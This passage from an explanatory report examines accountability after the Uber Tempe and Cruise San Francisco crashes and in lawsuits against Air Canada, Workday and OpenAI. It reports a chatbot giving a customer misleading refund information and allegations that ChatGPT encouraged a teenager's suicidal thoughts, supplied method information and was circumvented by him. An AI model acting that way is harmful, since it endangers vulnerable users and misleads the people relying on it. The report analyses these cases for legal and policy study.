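While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

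The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and failing to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency of people who monitor a reliable machine to stop paying attention. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

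The evidence about Uber was damaging. Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

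Uber also knew that its drivers used their phones. Cameras filmed them at work, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

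Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside without applying for permission or describing their precautions. The cars only had to meet the rules for ordinary traffic.

### An investigator that may not assign blame

Under its regulations, the Board investigates to find facts, not to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. It can question a company, judge its conduct and recommend changes, but someone else must impose any penalty for a road crash. In this respect, it resembles the audit offices in Bovens's account of diagonal accountability. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code allows fines of up to $1,000 a day for breaking certain rules on investigations, but only in aviation. It also bars the use of any "part of a report of the Board" as evidence in a civil action for damages.

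Rosa (2018) explains in *Federal Accident Investigations* that courts have long admitted the factual reports of the Board's investigators despite this rule, but have excluded the Board's conclusions about probable cause. When a single document contains both, as the Tempe report does, courts have excluded all of it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes one such ruling. In a Georgia case over a plane crash, the plaintiffs offered to keep the Board's findings in their complaint but remove its name, and the judge refused. A lawyer suing Uber could therefore probably have used the investigators' data about the car, but not the Board's conclusion that Uber's safety culture was inadequate.

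Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that people speak more freely to an investigator when someone else is responsible for assigning blame. An engineer who expects his words to come up in a lawsuit will say as little as he can, so investigators will learn less about how to prevent the next crash.

The rule arose partly to protect airlines. After 1926 the US Department of Commerce had to investigate air crashes while also promoting aviation. It published a few full reports but stopped when the airlines objected. Officials argued that pilots would not talk if their statements became public, since they feared losing their jobs and the department could not compel witnesses to appear. They also worried that lawsuits would put airlines out of business. Secrecy became untenable after a crash in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. In 1934 Congress required the department to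 publish the probable cause of every fatal crash and let it summon witnesses, and in return barred the reports from court.

The power to summon witnesses removed part of the case for the bar, though a reluctant witness can still claim to remember very little. In Tempe, Uber's conduct supports that case better than Vasquez's does. Uber gave investigators comprehensive data, including a playback of what the sensors had recorded, and discussed its failings with them. Vasquez told them that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet drivers used to see the route and note unusual events, but its records showed that she had not used it for about 19 minutes.

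The statute covers only damages suits, so it helped Vasquez less than Uber, the obvious target of such a suit. Vasquez had more to fear from a criminal trial, where the statute did not protect her, and she had the most to lose by being candid. The Australian rule in the Robodebt case was the opposite, since prosecutors could not use compelled answers against the people who gave them.

### Thompson's objection

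Thompson's complaint about the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 applies to any no-blame inquiry, including one meant only to prevent a repetition. He wants such an inquiry to establish who made which decisions and what realistic alternatives they had, because someone who seems to have done a job badly may have had an impossible job. He thinks the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill did better. It also avoided assigning specific blame, but it listed identifiable mistakes, many of them traceable to particular people or small groups.

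The Tempe report comes closer to the Deepwater Horizon inquiry. The Board said when Uber removed the second driver, gave the company's reason and explained what protection was lost. But it did not identify who had approved the change, whether anyone had objected, or whether those responsible knew about the drivers caught using phones. The report names nobody at Uber, including Vasquez. It follows her gaze almost second by second because Uber had a camera pointed at her, but there was no comparable record of its managers' decisions.

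This gap seems to have mattered less for prevention than Thompson would expect. Uber commissioned its own reviews, and by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had brought back the second driver, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. If a driver looked away for several seconds, new cameras alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department under an experienced head, much like the overseer Thompson recommends. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

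A no-blame report can still lead to a safer system, because a company can privately trace and correct its own decisions. Thompson's objection is much stronger for accountability, because the public and a manager's next employer still cannot tell whether that manager ignored a warning.

### What happened to each contributor

Prosecutors settled the question of Uber's criminal liability first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. According to Jones Day (2019), a law firm, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. Shepardson and Somerville (2019), in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*, reported that she wanted the Tempe police to investigate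 Vasquez further. Polk decided about Uber without the Board's findings on the company's safety culture, because the Board did not adopt its report until November.

Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Meyer (2019) reported. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but it also spares the company from explaining its decisions in open court.

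Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test. The state faced only the Board's criticism. When the Board issued its report, Arizona still had not changed its requirements, and other companies could test cars there just as Uber had.

No engineer or manager at Uber appears to have faced charges. In her letter, Polk cleared the corporation and gave the public no account of what its engineers and managers had done.

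Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that a court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour once she completed probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

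### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, protecting the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

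Much of this fits Vasquez. Uber made her the last safeguard and had her watch for rare failures, a task people are known to do very poorly. The software waited a second for her to act without alerting her, and the alert came too late for anyone to respond. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when". Vasquez was the only contributor identified by the Board who was convicted of a crime.

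Her own conduct counts against the idea, because she could have taken over at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she would have had a few seconds if she had been watching the road. Uber had told her not to use a phone while driving. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The Board called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may explain why a driver's attention drifts after months of uneventful trips, but it is a weaker excuse for her decision to start a television show before the car left for the public road.

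Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. If so, a tool that Uber gave its staff had distracted her, and Uber's share of the responsibility would be larger. But she had told the Board's investigators that the company phone was on the passenger seat and her own phone was in her purse. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

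Vasquez was responsible by Thompson's criteria, since her inattention contributed to the death and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. It was reasonable to make her answer for her inattention. A court could have applied the same criteria to whoever decided that one person was enough, or that nobody needed to watch the recordings, but none ever did. Elish's idea therefore describes the treatment of Uber's managers better than it describes any injustice to Vasquez.

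### The six recommendations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited companies to submit assessments of their own safety precautions, but did not require or evaluate them. By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test self-driving cars in California alone. In two recommendations, the Board asked NHTSA to require the assessments and to check whether the precautions were adequate.

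The NTSB (2019) sent these recommendations to NHTSA on 11 December and asked for an answer within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, just before the deadline. It does not appear to have adopted either recommendation since. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes, which gives it information only after a crash has happened. The review programme it proposed in January 2025 would again be voluntary.

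Under two more recommendations, Arizona would require every company that wanted to test to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and would have experts review it. Arizona does not appear to have done either. A fifth recommendation was for the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage all the states to adopt the same measures, but the association cannot make them do so.

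The last recommendation was that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. Uber had already begun and expected to finish by 2024. In January 2021 it completed the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, and stopped testing its own self-driving cars.

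## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: a report to regulators who could suspend a permit

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could only make recommendations to Uber. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), faced regulators with more power because it needed permits from two California agencies to carry passengers in driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise briefed the regulators the next day without mentioning the dragging. Three weeks later, the state suspended its permits.

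### Why the car moved again

The most detailed account comes from investigators the companies paid. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the crash. Cruise filed both reports with the state's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

The woman was crossing against the signal at about 9.29 pm when a Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car doing about 19 mph. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent thought a human driver in the Cruise car's position probably could not have avoided her either.

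The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its software chose what to do after a collision based partly on which part of the car had been hit. It used data from lidar sensors, which by then could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so it classified the crash as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, and moved only because its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

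The car drove on with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What Cruise knew and what it told each regulator

At 3.45 the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in a group chat that the car appeared to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed. By 6.28 staff had a 45-second video from the car's cameras that showed the dragging. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and they decided not to amend Cruise's own public statement. Press staff kept telling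 reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian.

Cruise planned to play the whole video for officials, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Notes from a preparatory meeting before the first federal briefing record a deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly".

That briefing, with the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, began at 10.30 am. The director of systems integrity played the video from home over a bad connection, and it kept freezing. At least two people there said he paused it at one point after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The director remarked, apparently about the rescue, that nobody would want a car to move while someone was trapped under it.

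Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 pm. Less than an hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report had not heard about the dragging. Cruise's rules required approval from the deputy general counsel, who had discussed it that morning, but nobody suggested adding the dragging, though the revisions changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. For a second report, due after ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no," meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal reported that there were no updates at all.

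Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and operate driverless cars, at 11.30 am. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) stated that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that they had shown the full video, and a search of the presenter's computer did not resolve the question. The firm thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video and that connection problems had disrupted it. Cruise and the DMV agree that nobody described the dragging. Two people told the firm they had heard that a Cruise employee at the meeting was relieved the DMV had not noticed.

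At 3.30 pm Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, this time without technical trouble. They asked to see it again, perhaps half a dozen times. When they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes.

A Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, but did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. He later said he had offered to show the video, which the commission's analyst denied. The commission requested the video on 5 October and received it on the 19th, the day the response was due. Cruise's written answer still described the car pulling over without mentioning the woman beneath it.

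### The duties Cruise had broken

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order had required manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise explains that, under the version in force in 2023, a company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. It had to report any material information it learned later by the 15th of the following month. Each report needed a narrative of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Federal law sets a civil penalty for breaking the order, and each day counts as a separate violation.

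Some Cruise employees said they thought the narrative needed to cover only the collision. Quinn Emanuel did not accept this explanation, which is hard to believe given the words "post-crash".

The state's rules were less specific. Cruise decided that the DMV's collision form applied only to cars on test permits, and this car was operating under a commercial service permit. But the DMV could suspend a permit if a company had misrepresented safety information, regardless of which forms it had filed.

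The utilities commission had let Cruise charge fares for driverless rides since June 2022, at first only at night on selected streets, under its *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). One condition of such permits was that companies send the commission every report the DMV's regulations required. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) argued that Cruise had broken this condition because the DMV had found Cruise's disclosure inadequate. That argument looks weak if no DMV form was due. The commission had a better argument under its general rule against misleading it, which a company can break by omitting an essential fact, even unintentionally.

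### The consequences

| Date | Consequence | Legal ground | Conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing | State regulations on unsafe vehicles, misrepresentation and unreasonable risk | The driving and the account of it |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars | Federal rules on safety defects | The driving |
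| 20 June 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay California $112,500 | Public Utilities Code, section 5378(b) | The account given to the commission |
| 26 September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and report regularly to NHTSA | Federal vehicle safety law, for breach of the Standing General Order | The first two written reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred for three years | Federal offence of providing a false record to impede an investigation | The written report to NHTSA |

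The suspension came 22 days after the crash, long before any of the fines. It had no end date and would have stayed in force even while Cruise waited for a hearing. It automatically halted the driverless passenger service that the utilities commission had licensed, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise then voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in other states.

The state fined Cruise only $112,500. Cruise first offered $75,000, then raised its offer after a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full facts. Chiem (2024), in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, dates the approval to 20 June. The fine was the maximum, as Claims Journal (2024) reported, but only under the section the judge had used to calculate it. The commission had also cited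 a section with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, or $1.5 million over 15 days. Because Cruise settled, nobody had to decide whether that section applied.

NHTSA announced its settlement with Cruise on 30 September, according to *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024). Besides paying a fine, Cruise had to report every 90 days on where its cars drove, which traffic laws they had broken, how its software had changed and how it measured the cars' safety. The reporting was to last two years, or three if NHTSA extended it. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details about its software's part in a crash.

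Together the three government penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024).

People lost their jobs as well. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November 2023. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, and Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. Most of those roughly 900 people cannot have been involved in the briefings. Bovens's corporate strategy, which holds the organisation answerable as a whole, often harms uninvolved employees in this way.

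In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. No regulator ordered this, but the suspension probably contributed, because by then Cruise had been without its California driverless permits for more than a year while its main competitor, Waymo, was expanding.

### The account and the driving

All three fines were for what Cruise told or failed to tell the authorities, not for hitting the woman or dragging her.

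The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on broader grounds. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV could probably have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, since it described the car's behaviour in its order as an unreasonable risk to the public. An honest briefing might therefore not have prevented the suspension, but it would have removed one of the DMV's main complaints and left Cruise with a fault it could fix. Cruise told NHTSA in the recall that the car would have stayed where it was with the new software.

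NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were generally cautious enough around pedestrians, but closed the case without a finding on that question. The investigation began in October 2023, after two reported crashes and two incidents that had appeared on social media. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case on 14 January 2025, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision and three an injury, and in all five collisions the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the investigation because the recall had dealt with the cars' behaviour after a crash and Cruise no longer had any cars on the road.

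Regulators can punish a false report more easily than bad driving, because they can check the report against the video and the instruction to include post-crash details. To judge the dragging, they have to decide how a car should behave in a situation its designers had not foreseen. But if regulators penalise only false reports, a company that reports every crash fully can keep having crashes until someone uses a separate power over safety, as the DMV did here.

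### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, which a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to do.

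Cruise later admitted more than this. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced that the company had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The admission is not conclusive, because a company that wants to avoid a trial has a strong reason to agree to prosecutors' terms. The law firm's finding is also weakened by the fact that the firm interviewed none of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that GM was also the firm's client and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

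Neither the commission's rule nor the Standing General Order required proof of intent, so the civil regulators did not have to resolve who at Cruise knew what, and the company's confusion about it was no defence. If the rules had required such proof, the confusion would have been a good defence, because so many people were involved. Quinn Emanuel wrote that "there was no captain of the ship." The paralegal who wrote the report did not know about the dragging, some of the people who briefed officials had never watched the full video, and the chief legal officer said he had gone into the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging, though more than 100 of their colleagues knew about it.

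The firm's report is nevertheless closer to what Thompson wants from an inquiry than the NTSB's report on Tempe. It names executives and draws on 205,000 documents, including chat messages, to trace what they knew almost minute by minute. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for commissioning and publishing it. But the utilities commission also relied on it and declined a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent investigation, SFist reported. The commission thus left much of the questioning to a firm that Cruise had hired. No Cruise employee appears to have faced criminal charges.

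### What made the chain work

Cruise might have got away with the omission if the DMV had been its only forum. The DMV left the briefing unaware of the dragging and, according to its order, learned of it only from "another government agency". On 11 October, the DMV told the utilities commission that it was seeking a longer video. Having several forums let officials compare accounts that Cruise had given separately, although Bovens describes such "many eyes" mainly as a burden on the actor.

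The comparison depended on the video, which was useful because regulators could insist on having it. If Cruise had given only verbal accounts, each agency would have had the same incomplete story. The car recorded the footage automatically, but Cruise controlled it and at one point considered showing regulators a clip that ended before its own car hit the woman. On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from six, without the front views that showed the impact most clearly. Cruise uploaded the original only after officials objected.

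The duty to report mattered because it made staying silent a violation. An employer in New York can decide privately that Local Law 144 does not cover its software, and the city may never find out. But Cruise could not plausibly decide that the federal order did not cover a crash in which a pedestrian was seriously injured, and when its report turned out to be incomplete, NHTSA could prove the breach from the report itself.

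The permits gave the DMV more leverage than any of the fines, because Cruise could have paid a fine and carried on, but it could not resume its driverless business in California until it had satisfied the DMV. To get the permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems and answer a list of questions, including why it had not shared complete data at first and whether the car's second movement had been an unreasonable risk. These requirements met Bovens's third condition, the duty to explain and justify.

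However, suspending Cruise's permit removed all its driverless cars from California's roads, including those that had caused no harm. Regulators may hesitate to do the same to a larger company that many people rely on for transport.

### Reporting since 2025

NHTSA relaxed the Standing General Order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the crashes the agency treats as most urgent, including any in which an automated car hits a pedestrian. The extra time may help a company that still doesn't know what happened write a better report. But many Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report, and both that report and the second, a week later, left it out.

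An early case under the new version came on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Within a week NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the same type of investigation it had opened into Cruise. The agency was examining whether the car had driven cautiously enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

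## Three lawsuits: an airline, a hiring software company and a chatbot developer

After the Cruise crash, regulators chose whether to act. Anyone with an injury that the law recognises can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a company that ignores the lawsuit will usually lose. The defendants in three recent cases had different roles in the supply chain. Air Canada deployed a chatbot, Workday sells hiring software to employers, and OpenAI develops ChatGPT. Only the Air Canada case, which was about a few hundred dollars, has produced a decision on who was at fault.

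### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and was still asking for it in February 2023, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a C$200 coupon.

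Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, though a court can enforce its orders. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case from the documents without a hearing. His decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is nine pages long.

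In a civil case, the person who sues normally has to prove that their claim is more likely true than not, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in one paragraph, writing that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The airline's argument is an unusually clear example of Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability,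 the computer as scapegoat.

He did so without any technical evaluation. Nobody told him how often the chatbot gave wrong answers, and the airline provided no information about what kind of software it was. He found the airline careless because its website contradicted itself and the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. A test might have helped Air Canada. If the airline had checked 1,000 of the chatbot's answers before launch and found 990 of them correct, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, and Moffatt might have lost even though the chatbot gave him a wrong answer.

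The airline's failure to provide evidence also hurt it in other ways. It relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but never produced them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It did not say what the bereavement fare would have been, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. Lawyers use the term "adverse inference" when an adjudicator assumes that evidence a party failed to produce, without a good explanation, would have hurt its case. New York's enforcement agency does not make that assumption when an employer has not posted an audit of its hiring software.

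Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The order did not require the airline to correct the chatbot or to look for other passengers who had received the same answer.

### Beyond the company the victim can see

Moffatt didn't need to know who had built the chatbot. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why suing someone further up the supply chain is harder. Several organisations each control one component, and the outcome depends on all of them. One of the paper's examples is a company that repackages Amazon's face recognition in exam-monitoring software it sells to universities. Thompson's many hands mostly belonged to one organisation, which had someone at the top, whereas usually nobody is in charge of a whole supply chain.

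Each company also knows little about the chain beyond the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms those deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". A developer often doesn't know what its customers' customers use a model for, and a deployer seldom knows how the developer trained or tested it. An evaluation at either end can therefore miss a danger that depends on both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when the components interact.

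Contracts then shift legal risk away from the companies with the most control. A large provider can do without any one of its many customers, so it can offer small customers standard terms and refuse to negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues write that providers use these terms to disclaim liability for what happens through their services, while reserving the right to change or withdraw those services at will. Suppose the hospital had such a contract with the company that sold it the triage software. When a patient died, the hospital would have to answer to the family, but it would have signed away its own claim against the company that chose the cut-off. The contract would not stop the family from suing that company, since they never signed it, but they might not know the company existed.

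Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, interprets the paper as showing that often no single company can legitimately be held accountable. That seems right, but a court can hold several companies liable, each for its own part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The practical obstacle is identifying these companies. Research on who supplies whom is still limited, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and an outsider without a court order has few ways to fill the gaps.

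### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. In February 2023 he sued Workday, the software vendor, but none of the companies that had turned him down.

Federal discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies. Workday had never been Mobley's prospective employer, and the court found that it wasn't an employment agency either, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the law also covers an employer's agents, those who act on its behalf. In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly given it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination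 Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim of disparate impact (also called adverse impact), which needs no proof of intent.

"Plausibly" matters because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether the law would then provide a remedy. The court has not found that Workday acted as anyone's agent or that its software disadvantages anybody.

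In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over, who could number in the millions, to join the age claim, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). They had until 7 March 2026 to sign up. Lin saw the central issue as whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could settle this however much weight each employer gave to the software's recommendations. That weight can exempt an employer from New York's Local Law 144, but it protects Workday much less in this case, at least for now. After discovery, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for one case.

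Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and data, answer written questions and testify under oath. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it if it still does not. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed in New York often could not get data from vendors, but Mobley's lawyers can request the same kind of data through discovery, and a federal judge can enforce the request.

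The most important evaluation in the case may therefore be one that experts carry out for the lawsuit. They could compare how often the software advanced older and younger applicants, much as an auditor in New York calculates an impact ratio. The New York audits don't help with the age claim because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Each side's lawyers will also challenge the other side's choice of data, so an expert who selected favorable data would, unlike the New York auditors, have to defend that choice under questioning.

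Lin ruled for the plaintiffs twice more in 2026. HR Dive reports that she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law gives job applicants no claim for disparate impact, a view that two appeals courts share. In June she also allowed nationwide claims under California's discrimination law, despite Workday's objection that it does not protect people who live and apply for jobs in other states. Lin held that the plaintiffs had said enough about Workday's part in the alleged misconduct from its California headquarters, according to *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026). New York City had put the duty to audit on employers largely because it could not reach vendors elsewhere, but a court in the vendor's home state can reach the vendor.

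But almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has ruled on whether the software discriminates, and a higher court could still accept Workday's reading of the age law.

### What the Raines have to prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

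Safety testing is central to their case. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing of GPT-4o, the model behind the version of ChatGPT their son used, into one week to launch ahead of Google. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs made a broader allegation about all eight early suits, including the Raines', in a memorandum filed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or guardrails. The Raines' complaint also says that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this suggests that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer.

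On the day Adam's family sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's protections. Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about contracts between companies, but OpenAI was using its terms in a similar way against Adam's family.

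The family's hardest task is probably to prove causation. A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault, and whether the link between them is close enough to make the defendant pay. In a case of suicide, a defendant can argue that the person's own decision broke the link. If the Raines rely on poor testing, they need to show that proper tests would have revealed that ChatGPT responded dangerously in conversations like Adam's, that OpenAI would then have corrected the fault or delayed the release, that the correction would have worked in his conversations, and that he would probably have lived. An evaluation can help show what tests would have revealed, and perhaps whether the correction would have worked. It is very little help in showing that Adam would have lived. The record of what he and the chatbot wrote is better evidence for that, along with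 testimony from people who knew him.

Causation is even harder to prove when a user harms someone else. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that it encouraged the gunman through ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

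Tests are more relevant to what OpenAI knew. Negligence is a lack of reasonable care, so a bad test result that managers saw and ignored would be strong evidence of it, as would a decision not to test. Metcalf and colleagues worried that companies have a legal incentive not to look for dangers. A negligence suit reduces that incentive, because a jury can find a company negligent for not looking.

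Strict product liability is easier for a plaintiff because it requires proof that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take it outside these rules, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families answer that they object to deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. No ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product appears to be public. The European Union's revised product liability law expressly covers software.

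### Thirty-three cases in one courtroom
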